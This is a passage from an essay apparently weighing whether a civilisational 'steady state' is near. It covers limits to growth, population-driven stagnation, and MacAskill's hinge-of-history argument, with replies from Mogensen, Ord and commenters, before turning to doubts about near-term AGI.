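| Waste heat that a planet can bear | Energy use rises about 1% a year | About 1,000 years or less | Balbi and Lingam |
| Total output of the sun | Energy use rises 2.3% a year | About 1,350 years | Center on Long-Term Risk |
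| Total output of every star in the galaxy | Energy use rises 2.3% a year | About 2,500 years | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| One of today's world economies per atom | Output rises 2% a year | About 8,200 years | Karnofsky |

The energy limits apply to the economy only if growth needs more energy. MacAskill mentions that the American economy grew by about 50 per cent over twenty years without using any more. Industry could also move into space, where its heat would not warm the Earth. None of the limits is close. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), people use around 0.01 per cent of the energy that reaches the Earth. If their energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would take about 925 years to equal the amount that arrives.

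### Whether value needs matter

Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson on Econlib (2009) that a standard of living is not made of atoms. He imagines a universe containing only one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever that person thinks of happens. If the person finds this as good as the real thing, Caplan asks, why not call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours? The philosopher Eric Schliesser makes a similar objection to MacAskill's later book, writing in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that he does not understand why the value people get from each atom could not keep rising.

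In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky considers an extreme version of this possibility. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person having a perfect year. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that level of value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend that is a couple of hundred years old to continue for another 10,000 years.

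Expanding into space would not sustain the trend either. If settlers spread out in all directions at a constant speed, the volume of space they can reach grows with the cube of time, so the matter available to them grows at a rate of 3/t, where t is years since they set out. That is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. Sandberg and Manheim also calculate that even if humanity turned the whole mass of the galaxy into people, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, growth over the next 100,000 years would average only about 0.3 per cent a year.

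Caplan's objection therefore works only if there is no limit to how much value a given amount of matter can hold. That seems unlikely, so it is reasonable to accept that growth of 2 per cent a year will end within 10,000 years.

### An outer limit

Ten thousand years is short compared with the possible lifetime of civilisation, but it is about a hundred times as long as people alive today can hope to see. MacAskill makes this point himself, though he thinks rapid growth is the best argument for the importance of the present. Someone who is 10 per cent confident that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should be at least 10 per cent confident that it falls within the roughly 10,000 years around us. If that 10 per cent is spread evenly, each century gets 0.1 per cent. The limits to growth give no reason to think that this century is more likely to be the most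 influential than the century around the year 5000.

The limits to growth would matter sooner if growth sped up. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most 250 years, or every month for at most 20. Hanson has extrapolated from the past jumps in the growth rate, when farming and then industry began, to a new era in which the economy doubles every week or two. At one doubling every 15 days, 10,000 years of growth at Hanson's original rate would take 27 years. But the physical limits are the same however fast civilisation approaches them, so the evidence for such an acceleration has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what AI can do.

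The argument is also limited to output and technology, and power and values can keep changing when neither is growing much. The world economy took about 600 years to double, from 920 to 1540, according to estimates that the Center on Long-Term Risk reproduces. In those centuries the Mongols conquered most of Asia, the Aztec empire rose and fell, and the Reformation split the Western Church.

Values can also settle while an economy is growing. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill compares history to molten glass that may cool and harden. His example is Chinese philosophy, which was open to many influences in the period of the Hundred Schools of Thought but had become much more rigid by the Song dynasty. Yet Song China was one of the most inventive and commercially successful societies of its time. Schliesser adds that the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period.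 He thinks the absence of an empire helps keep values diverse, though he expects other social conditions and institutions can too.

Sandberg and Manheim point out that a limit to growth would not by itself determine the long-run future. Exponential growth must give way to something slower, but that turning point need not be near. Nothing about it makes earlier decisions irreversible either, since civilisation might stop growing, think carefully for a long time and then change direction.

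### Growth could slow much earlier

An economy can stop growing long before it reaches physical limits. For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes this trend as a nearly straight line that pointed to infinite growth in the early twenty-first century, until it broke around 1960. The world economy was growing by nearly 6 per cent a year in 1965. By 2012 it had doubled three times, which in the past had brought faster growth, but growth had fallen to about 3.5 per cent.

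*The future of growth* describes what would happen if the growth rate had peaked in 1965 and then fell at the same pace as it had risen. The rate would be 1 per cent in 2082, 0.5 per cent in 2162 and 0.13 per cent in 2992, when the economy would be only 32 times as large as in 2012. On this path, civilisation would be close to an economic plateau within two centuries, after very few more doublings. But nothing guarantees that the fall will mirror the rise, and the essay gives the model only some weight.

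The causes of growth give better reasons to expect a slowdown than the shape of a curve does. Growth in the richest countries depends mostly on new ideas, since they cannot catch up by copying others. American growth averaged 2.5 per cent a year from 2000 to 2020, but about 2 per cent in the last five years of that period. To explain this decline, MacAskill cites Robert Gordon, who argues that inventions such as electricity and the car transformed life in ways that can happen only once. He also cites Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes much of the slowdown to smaller families and a shift towards services, which Vollrath regards as results of success.

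A third economist, Charles Jones, connects growth to population. More people means more researchers, who find more ideas, but each further idea takes more work. A simple version of this model is

g = θL / A^β,

where g is the growth rate of productivity, L is the number of researchers, A is the level of productivity, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and θ is a constant. If L grows at a rate n, productivity eventually grows at n/β, so lasting growth requires a growing population. If L instead shrinks at a rate m, productivity approaches a ceiling of

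(1 + βg₀/m)^(1/β)

times its present level, where g₀ is its growth rate today. With g₀ and m both at 1 per cent a year and β at 3, productivity never rises more than 59 per cent above its present level.

MacAskill uses Switzerland to illustrate the same idea. If all the world's new technology came from Switzerland, progress would be very slow, and a shrinking world would eventually have no more researchers than Switzerland has now. Schliesser objects that this ignores how many people could do research if the rest of the world were as well educated as the Swiss. In the model, having ten times as many researchers would raise the ceiling on productivity substantially, from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's level, but productivity would still stop rising.

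Jones does not present his result as a forecast, and he lists three ways it could fail: AI could help produce ideas, medicine could stop people dying, and groups with high fertility could come to outnumber the rest. The result also depends on the model. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research is strong enough. A slowdown from falling population is plausible over the next century or two, but AI is already helping to produce ideas, and how much it helps will probably matter more than the birth rate.

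### A steady state or a long pause

A stagnant economy need not be fragile. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) describes an earlier model in which economies without growth are generally no less stable than growing ones, though some economists worry that interest payments would cause a stagnant economy to collapse. MacAskill thinks humanity might remain mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years if progress slows.

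A shrinking population is harder to sustain. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) discusses what might happen after the world's population peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084. The population might level off, or it might oscillate if falling living standards reduced what people give up by having children and so raised the birth rate again. The paper predicts that the decline will continue. At 1 per cent a year, fewer than 10,000 people would be left after about 1,400 years. Stagnation would then have led to a steady state only through extinction or near-extinction.

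Differences in fertility would probably make such stagnation temporary. Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, who have far more children than their neighbours. Suppose one such group makes up 0.1 per cent of humanity and grows by 2 per cent a year, with its children staying in the group, while everyone else declines by 0.5 per cent a year. It would be the majority in about 280 years. Population growth would resume, research might follow, and the world would have very different values from those it had when growth stopped.

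Hanson expects a more permanent state to follow eventually. In his essay *Dream Time*, he predicts that new discoveries will become rare and that population will grow until most people live near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. He expects habits that don't help people survive and reproduce to disappear, leaving what he calls "slow stable adaptive eons". In a look back at Overcoming Bias fifteen years later, he wrote that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful the return to adaptive behaviour might be. Even if he is right about the outcome, the end of growth would only be the start of this process.

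Stagnation would itself be a steady state only if something kept both research and rival ways of life from reviving. A world government could do this, but the condition would then last because of the government. Without one, a plateau is better understood as a delay, which gives later events more time to undo what people do now.

### Fast change and long-term plans

MacAskill thinks fast change can both help and hinder people who want to influence the long run. If a few critical technologies will decide the future, a society that invents things quickly is more likely to reach one of them in any given century. But fast change also makes long-term plans less reliable, because nobody can foresee the inventions that will disrupt them. In a stable society it is easier to design and fund a project that will do good in 200 years. Since most people care mainly about their own time, many of the best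 of these projects would still be available to anyone patient enough to take them up.

A small extension of the earlier model shows how these effects combine. Let v be the pace of innovation, with today's pace equal to 1, and suppose the critical technology is K years away at that pace. It then arrives after K/v years. Some drift comes simply from the passage of time, as founders die and supporters lose interest, and some comes from new technology. If the drift rate is c + dv, the chance that a plan survives until the critical technology arrives is

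e^(−cK/v − dK).

Faster innovation reduces the first loss, because people have fewer years in which to die or lose interest, but not the second, because the same inventions still have to come first. If K is 100 years and c and d are both 0.5 per cent, the chance of survival is 22 per cent at half today's pace of innovation, 37 per cent at today's pace, 47 per cent at twice today's pace and 58 per cent at ten times.

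People also need time to prepare. If the effect they can have builds up at the same rate as in the earlier example, their influence is 22 per cent of the maximum at half today's pace of innovation, 37 per cent at today's pace, 43 per cent at twice that pace and 23 per cent at ten times that pace. On these assumptions, someone hoping to shape the long run would have the most influence in a world that changed somewhat faster than ours, and would have about as little at ten times today's pace as at half of it.

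## Whether our generation is likely to be so well placed

If a steady state is near and people can still affect which one it is, those alive today have an influence that almost nobody else in a very long history will share, which is a surprising thing to believe about oneself. Baumann worries in *How can we influence the long-term future?* that people are biased towards overestimating their own impact, and says they should give such beliefs a lower prior probability. He therefore concludes that the end of history is probably not near, and guesses that a steady state is less than 50 per cent likely within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction.

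The guess is compatible with a higher chance of a near steady state than it seems to be. If the chance of reaching a steady state within 1,000 years were just under 50 per cent, and the chance were the same in each century, it would be almost 7 per cent for the next hundred years. In the earlier worked example, a 10 per cent chance of the near case accounted for at least a fifth of the expected value of acting now.

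### The hinge of history

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He expected new technology to soon let people transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy.

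In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert this claim without arguing for it. He describes two pictures of history that could support it. In the first, the Time of Perils, humanity gains the power to destroy itself before it gains the wisdom to control that power. This makes the present special only if the danger is temporary. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent a century for ever, humanity could expect only about ten more centuries, and there would be no vast future to protect. If the risk were going to rise, later people might have more important work to do. In the second picture, Value Lock-In, some technology, most likely superintelligent AI, lets those who control it entrench their values indefinitely.

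MacAskill then turns Parfit's claim into one about influentialness, the expected good that someone can do by spending one unit of resources directly at a given time. Influentialness depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but was not influential. It also depends on access, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use opportunities that exist only in government offices and laboratories. But people can be influential without using their influence. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if they said nothing.

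MacAskill defines the hinge of history hypothesis as the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests reading "among the very most influential" as "in the top million", and he thinks the hypothesis is quite unlikely to be true.

### The base-rate argument

His main argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should begin by reasoning as if they were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot with no other evidence about how funny they are should think they have a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the country's 100 funniest residents.

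The same reasoning gives a very low starting probability, or prior, for the hinge hypothesis. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Settling a thousandth of the galaxy's stars at the same density would raise this to a trillion trillion. Even if only 100 trillion people are to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

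1,000,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 100 million,

which MacAskill compares to winning the lottery.

Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Getting from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 10 would take a factor of around 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

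The case for a near lock-in or a time of perils consists mostly of informal arguments about events that have not happened. MacAskill sees no reason to give these arguments much more weight than the evidence from a good trial, let alone three million times as much. Factors multiply when pieces of evidence are independent, so fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, would give a combined factor of more than 10 million. But the arguments about AI share many assumptions, so several could fail together.

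### Why the claim is fishy

People rightly believe some things that were extremely improbable beforehand. The chance of dealing a shuffled pack of cards in any particular order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet nobody who sees all the cards dealt face up doubts the order they came in.

MacAskill replies that the hinge hypothesis is fishy as well as improbable, like dealing a pack in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit in turn. A much better explanation than luck for such a deal is that nobody shuffled the cards. If a dealer forgets to shuffle a new pack one time in a thousand, a perfectly ordered deal is about 10⁶⁵ times more likely to result from a forgotten shuffle than from a proper one. Likewise, people who seem to find themselves at the hinge of history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning.

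He thinks such mistakes are easy to make because current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and because people who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to exaggerate the risk. He quotes Li Si, a minister of the state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unite China, but its dynasty fell within fifteen years. Li Si was partly right, since the model of a single empire survived for two thousand years, but he overestimated what Qin could secure for itself.

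The forum post in which MacAskill first set out the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), puts a number on the problem. It asks about centuries instead of people, and uses a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential. MacAskill assumes that people at the true hinge would certainly have evidence of it, and that people in other centuries would have similar evidence 1 per cent of the time. The probability that we are really at the hinge is then

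0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

He considers 1 per cent conservative, because it allows for only one false alarm in the past 10,000 years. He lists many possible ones, including the births of the major religions, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. After considering all the arguments, he put the probability at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, though he said the range felt made up and very unstable.

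The false-alarm rate is the least well-supported number in this calculation. A Protestant in 1520 had good reason to think the age was momentous, but had nothing comparable to error-corrected copies of a loyal AI to explain how its outcome could last for millions of years. If the list should include only people with evidence as detailed as ours, there are few or no past cases, and the rate is hard to estimate. With a rate of 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent. The historical record does not show that the rate is that low, but it does not clearly support 1 per cent either.

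The 2019 post also considers the more exotic possibility that future people might run many detailed simulations of the hinge of history, so that anyone who seems to live there may well be in one, with no real future to influence. A commenter replied that this need not reduce the value of acting as if one's life were real. If people at the hinge influence 10⁶⁰ lives and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times, the real people still influence 10¹⁰ lives for every simulated copy, so most of the expected value of acting well comes from the case in which they are real.

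### Parfit's hinge and the size of the future

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects to how MacAskill formulates the claim. Parfit thought our time important because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that preventing extinction was not urgent. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which is compatible with a substantial chance of extinction soon.

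The change makes a large difference to the prior. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that a million centuries remain. The expected number of centuries, E(N), is about 900,000. It is tempting to conclude that the chance of living in the most influential of them is 1/E(N), or roughly 1 in 900,000. But the self-sampling assumption requires averaging the chance over the possible futures, which gives

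E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 10 per cent.

Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is then at least 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the figure MacAskill gets by assuming a trillion trillion future people. In a comment on Mogensen's reply, Vasco Grilo used the corrected formula and estimated that the prior for this being the most important century is below about 1 per cent. Using the reciprocal of the expected population instead gives a prior of less than 10⁻¹⁸.

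Mogensen is right about the mathematics and about what Parfit meant, but his correction helps Parfit less than these figures suggest. In the example with centuries, nearly all of the 10 per cent comes from the possibility that this century is the last, in which case it is the most influential of those remaining because there are no others. If a million centuries follow, the chance that this one is the most influential is still one in a million.

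That small number also limits how likely Parfit's own view can be. Let H be the claim that a future of a million centuries depends on what people do in this one, and suppose that if H is true, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If H is true and humanity survives, this century is the most influential of a million. If the prior for that outcome is at most one in a million, the prior for H can be at most two in a million. MacAskill similarly argues that Parfit would have had to give the hinge hypothesis more than a 10 per cent chance unless he thought humanity was almost certain to destroy itself. Mogensen's reformulation therefore avoids the base-rate argument only for those who expect humanity not to survive.

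### Ord's alternative prior

Ord disputes MacAskill's uniform prior in his comments on the 2019 post. He agrees that if the prior were correct, the evidence could not overcome it. But he thinks early centuries should get more weight than late ones, because some of the events that would make a century important, such as extinction or the lock-in of values, can happen only once. Such an event can happen in a later century only if it hasn't happened in an earlier one.

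His example uses Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If an event has failed to happen in n periods, and its chance per period could at first have been anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the chance that it happens in the next period is

1 / (n + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord thinks it is better to measure history in lives than in years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by this measure the next century is roughly a twentieth of human history, and the chance rises to about 5 per cent. He prefers a slightly different starting assumption, which gives 2.5 per cent. Modest evidence could then raise the chance above 10 per cent.

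MacAskill replied that this rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. The probabilities also fail to add up. If exactly three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential. But when the rule is applied to each in turn, the chance that any of them is comes to

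1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the first mammals gives a much lower figure than counting from the industrial revolution. In the later chapter, MacAskill adds that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people had very probably already lived.

Ord accepted some of this. The simplest version of his rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of 2,000 centuries passing without a pivotal event, and he conceded that this reflects poorly on the prior. He said he would not use the rule for superlatives, such as who is strongest, when the total population is fixed. He would use it if the number of people to come were radically unknown, because the first person is then much more likely to be the strongest than the thousandth, who may never live. He would also use it for events that rule out later ones of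 the same kind. He thought MacAskill's approach proved too much. It assumed a very long future, which made a critical event next century look almost impossible, but humanity could have such a future even if it faced a 50 per cent chance of extinction next century and survived.

Another commenter proposed a prior between these, averaging over several simple patterns in which influence rises, falls, stays level or peaks at some point. The commenter first gave the next ten centuries a 1 per cent chance of containing the most influential moment. They then adjusted for the fact that earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse, which raised the estimate to 2 per cent and put the chance that the moment had already passed above 50 per cent.

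### Two claims that need different priors

Much of the disagreement between Ord and MacAskill arises because they are assigning probabilities to different claims, as MacAskill himself says. Ord estimates the chance that a lock-in or an extinction happens this century, while MacAskill estimates the chance that he is one of the most influential people ever.

A commenter on the 2019 post uses the name Steve to illustrate the difference between a first and a superlative. The first year in which anyone had the name is likely to come fairly early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come much later. The beginning of a steady state is a first, so its prior needs to account for how long civilisation has gone without one and for the fact that an early steady state would rule out a later one. Being the most influential is a superlative, so its prior needs to account for everyone else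 who might be the most influential.

The number of future people therefore counts against the claim that our generation is unusually influential, but not directly against the claim that a steady state is near. In the earlier example, the asteroid that nobody could deflect would bring a steady state within forty years without giving anyone alive unusual influence. Similarly, if competition will soon produce a permanent regime whatever anyone does, nobody alive now has unusual influence, even if 100 trillion people then live under that regime.

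Even when people can choose the outcome, few of those alive at the time may have a part in it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a steady state will begin this century, a 50 per cent chance that people can steer it if it does, and 10 billion people alive during the century. If the million most influential people ever would then all be among them, a randomly chosen person's chance of being one is

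0.2 × 0.5 × (1,000,000 / 10,000,000,000) = 1 in 100,000.

Someone can therefore think that civilisation may be close to a steady state and still doubt that any particular person is among the most influential who will ever live.

Self-sampling does lower the probability that three things are all true: a steady state is near, people now can steer it, and a vast number of people will live afterwards. If all three are true, some people today are in an extraordinary position. A commenter on Ord's reply lists three possible explanations for this apparent coincidence: we are extremely lucky; we are not really early, because the future is short or because we live in a simulation; or early people do not have unusual influence after all. The base-rate argument does not show which explanation is right. The third could be true because a steady state is far away or because a near one is beyond anyone's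 control.

Baumann argues that our generation is unlikely to be in a uniquely influential position, and concludes that the end of history is probably not near. His premise supports only the weaker conclusion that, if the end is near, people probably have less control over it than they imagine. Showing that a steady state is distant requires evidence about the world, such as how slowly technology is advancing or how quickly regimes still collapse.

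### Only the times we can reach

Most of history is irrelevant to someone deciding what to do now, because we can't pass resources to past periods such as the Axial Age, when several of the major religions began, and perhaps can't keep a fund safe for a million years. Greg Lewis, a commenter whom MacAskill credits, argued that our time should be compared only with times to which we can pass resources. MacAskill uses the name Restricted-HH for the resulting claim that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years.

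If 100 billion people live in that period, the prior probability of being in the top million is 1 in 100,000, and a Bayes factor of about 11,000 would raise it to 10 per cent. MacAskill says this hypothesis is much more plausible than the original one, but still improbable at the outset. The prior is much higher for centuries than for individual people. Since 1,000 years contain ten centuries, the prior probability that this one is the most influential is 1 in 10, and a Bayes factor of 9 would raise it to 50 per cent.

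The two priors differ by a factor of 10,000 because only one person in 10,000 can be in the top million of a century of 10 billion people. But people have other ways to find out whether they are well placed within their own time. A minister who drafts AI laws and a subsistence farmer live in the same century and know that their opportunities differ. The prior of 1 in 10 is more useful for judging a whole generation's position, and ordinary evidence can overcome it.

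MacAskill first replies that someone who believes superintelligence will settle the whole future cannot claim only that this is the most important time in the next 1,000 years, because their belief implies that it is the most important time ever. This is true, but it concerns what such a person should believe more than what anyone should do. His second reply, which bears directly on action, is that most of the reasons for calling our time special apply equally to the next few centuries.

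One of these reasons is that humanity still lives on a single planet, which MacAskill says could make people more influential in three ways. A single disaster could kill everyone. Civilisation is small compared with what it may become, so a given sum of money is a larger share of total resources now than it would be later. And almost anyone can communicate instantly with almost anyone else, whereas a message to the nearest other star system would take four years.

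He thinks the argument from the small size of civilisation should make the hinge hypothesis much more probable. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trillion will live in total and that the million most influential must be among the first 200 billion. Learning that one is in that early group raises the prior probability of being among the most influential by a factor of 500, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 200,000. To raise that probability to 10 per cent, the remaining evidence would then need a Bayes factor of about 22,000 rather than around 10 million.

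But the single-planet period could last for tens of thousands of years if, as MacAskill thinks possible, progress slows. Even if people spread through the solar system, they could still talk to each other easily, since light crosses the asteroid belt's diameter in about an hour. A second planet would also remove less risk than it seems. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits Earth in a given year is only about one in a hundred million. In *The precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six and attributes almost two thirds of it to misaligned AI, which could probably reach a second planet. Living on one planet thus helps explain why the early millennia might matter more than later ones, but gives little reason to favour the twenty-first century over the twenty-fifth. MacAskill says the same of rapid economic growth.

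### Whether influence grows with knowledge

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge hypothesis is that people's influentialness has risen through history because their knowledge has, and that both will probably keep rising. This argument does not depend on a prior.

MacAskill imagines a well-educated European man in 1600 who wants to do as much good as possible. The man believes that witches can raise storms, that mice arise from piles of straw and that the sun goes round the Earth. He knows nothing of most threats to human survival and could do nothing about them if he did. He also regards women and people of other races and religions as his moral inferiors, and thinks torture a fitting punishment for heretics. MacAskill would rather this man passed his money on to us than spent it on improving the long-run future.

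MacAskill thinks we are also better placed than people were in 1920 or 1970, though the comparison is closer. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. MacAskill expects similar discoveries to come. For instance, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value, or knows how well civilisation would recover from a collapse. If we have a 60 per cent chance of using a sum of money well and our successors would have an 80 per cent chance, they can do a third more expected good with it. Parfit thought secular ethics was at a very early stage, which fits badly with his claim that the decisive period had arrived.

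Mogensen doubts that there is a trend of rising influence. MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300. These comparisons would look the same if the present were just one unusually influential period. But by MacAskill's own self-sampling reasoning, we should be slow to believe that we live in such a period.

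The definition of influentialness also causes problems. MacAskill uses our own probabilities to calculate expected good. But given what we know now, a doctor in 1600 could have done enormous good by washing his hands and urging his colleagues to do the same. His ignorance made him unlikely to choose this, but did not reduce the good it would have done. Moral error raises the same difficulty, because MacAskill measures how much good people could do, not how much they did. Mogensen suggests asking what past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good by their own beliefs, and then valuing the result by ours.

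He finds the distinction between spending and investing harder to repair. MacAskill's definition covers only direct spending, and he counts both saving money and recruiting other altruists as investment. Yet he suggests that someone in 1600 could have had direct influence by shaping the values of their time through religious institutions. It is not clear why winning converts to altruism should count as investment if winning converts to a faith counts as direct influence. Calling every action with distant benefits an investment would not help, because everything a longtermist does would then be investment.

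Even if influentialness is clearly defined, a rising trend in it might not favour waiting. Suppose a unit of resources could do 1 unit of good in 1600, whether someone spent or invested it, and can do 10 either way today. Influentialness has risen tenfold, but spending has never been worse than investing. Mogensen argues that to learn from the past whether to wait, one has to compare spending with investing at each date, which MacAskill does not do.

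A commenter on the 2019 post challenged the historical premise more directly. Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing discussed whether machines could be as intelligent as people, and some scientists of the early twentieth century worried about engineered plagues. An altruist looking for threats to humanity could have found both and been one of the few people working on them. Founding a new field of research does far more good per person than making an established one 1 per cent larger, so influence per unit of resources can fall as knowledge and funding grow. This seems to be the strongest objection to the trend since 1920. It is less persuasive about 1600, when an altruist would hardly have known which field to found.

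MacAskill acknowledges that the argument also depends on a view about ethics. If there are moral truths to discover, our successors will probably know more of them. But if people just want the future to reflect their own values, successors with different values may use the resources they inherit for ends their benefactors would dislike. A Victorian who cared only about Victorian values, for example, would have had less reason to leave the work to us.

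More knowledge is useful only while there is still something to decide. Suppose that learning raises what a unit of resources can do by 1 per cent a year, and that each year carries a chance h that the long-run outcome is settled for good. The expected influentialness of people t years from now, relative to ours, is then

e^((0.01 − h)t).

If h is 0.07 per cent a year, the highest constant rate consistent with Baumann's guess, people a century from now can expect to be about 2.5 times as influential as we are. If h is 2 per cent, they can expect to be only 37 per cent as influential, because a steady state will probably have arrived by then. The inductive argument therefore cannot show that a steady state is distant, and it gives us reason to expect more influential successors only if we already think a steady state is unlikely to come first.

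### How MacAskill's view had changed by 2025

In 2020 MacAskill concluded that the most influential people were probably yet to be born, but by 2025 he was working full time on preparing for AGI. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. The shares resolved by all centuries can't total more than 100%, so at most two later centuries could be expected to resolve as much as this one, which would make ours far from typical.

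This is not quite the hinge hypothesis, however, because a century can settle a great deal without giving the people in it much influence per unit of resources, especially if billions of people are spending trillions of dollars on conflicting aims. But MacAskill also argues that people can steer the outcome, so he clearly thinks our position is more unusual than he used to think.

When his interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked about his earlier scepticism, he said his view had changed with the kind of reasoning he trusted. He had relied on the "outside view", which means treating the present as typical and expecting broad trends to continue. The alternative, the "inside view", means trying to understand what is driving events. He had been informally comparing the two, and thought people who used the inside view had made better predictions about the spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines,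 the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He regretted not keeping a formal record. He also said that superforecasters, people with excellent results in forecasting contests, did not share many of his new views.

A good record of forecasting technology weakens the fishiness argument, which assumes that people reason unreliably about the importance of their own time, because it makes a false alarm less likely. But the forecasts he lists came true within months or years, and none tests whether anyone can foresee which values will last for a million years. They support his view of when AGI will arrive more than his view of what will follow.

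He also gave a reason, missing from his earlier chapter, to single out the coming decade. AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending, taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This expansion can happen only once and can't continue for centuries, as rapid growth in general might, but it should bring unusually fast progress towards AGI while it lasts. If AGI makes a steady state possible, that is a stronger reason to think the period just before AGI is special than any based on growth or on living on one planet.

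MacAskill has explained why he changed his mind, but not exactly what became of the base-rate argument. In the interview he does not identify a faulty premise or offer a new prior, and *Persistent Path-Dependence* does not list the hinge chapter in its bibliography. One could accept everything he said about AI and still ask whether the evidence amounts to a Bayes factor of millions. His best answer is probably the one his critics gave, that a factor of that size is needed only to claim that we are among the most influential people in all of history, not that a steady state may be near.

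He keeps part of the inductive argument in his later work. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, not before it. He still expects money to do more good if it is spent later, but "later" may now mean only a few years from now.

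## Doubts about near-term transformative AI, and how far they weaken the case

Most of the reasons for expecting a steady state within a century or two depend on AI. The physical limits to growth could be thousands of years away, and the lasting institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would need AI systems to preserve and enforce their founders' values. An engineered pandemic, for example, could still cause extinction without AI, but Ord attributes most of this century's existential risk to AI.

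For AI to bring a steady state soon, AGI has to be near, it has to transform the world quickly, and power and values have to settle as a result. People can doubt any of these claims separately, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years. If it does, they think there is a 75 per cent chance that it transforms the world within another 20 years, and then a 50 per cent chance that power and values settle. The chance that AI brings a steady state within 50 years is

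0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30 per cent.

A sceptic could reduce this to 2 per cent by giving AGI only a 5 per cent chance of arriving in time, or by giving each of the three claims a 27 per cent chance.

### Baumann's argument in 2018

Baumann argued in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) that the probability of building AGI within 10 years was no more than 1–2 per cent, not the 10 per cent that others had claimed. By AGI he meant AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. He preferred a definition on which autonomous machines contribute at least half of the world economy, but did not think the choice mattered much.

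Baumann's main argument was that if AGI were so close, he would expect to see ground-breaking progress all the time, not just ordinary results in machine learning. His example of a ground-breaking result was a program that could play many games well after training on only one. Some people thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was a breakthrough of this kind. Baumann was less impressed, and in any case saw nothing comparable in the two and a half years that followed.

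He thought a sudden acceleration in progress was possible but saw little reason to expect one. AI systems could not vastly accelerate research until they were highly intelligent. Technologies that attract a lot of investment also tend to improve smoothly, as the top speed of cars and the capacity of computer memory did. A sudden jump would be even less likely if intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, because AI would have to improve at all of them. More money might help, but there was already great excitement about AI, and money cannot quickly produce more talented researchers. He also mentioned predictions of another "AI winter", a period of declining interest in the field.

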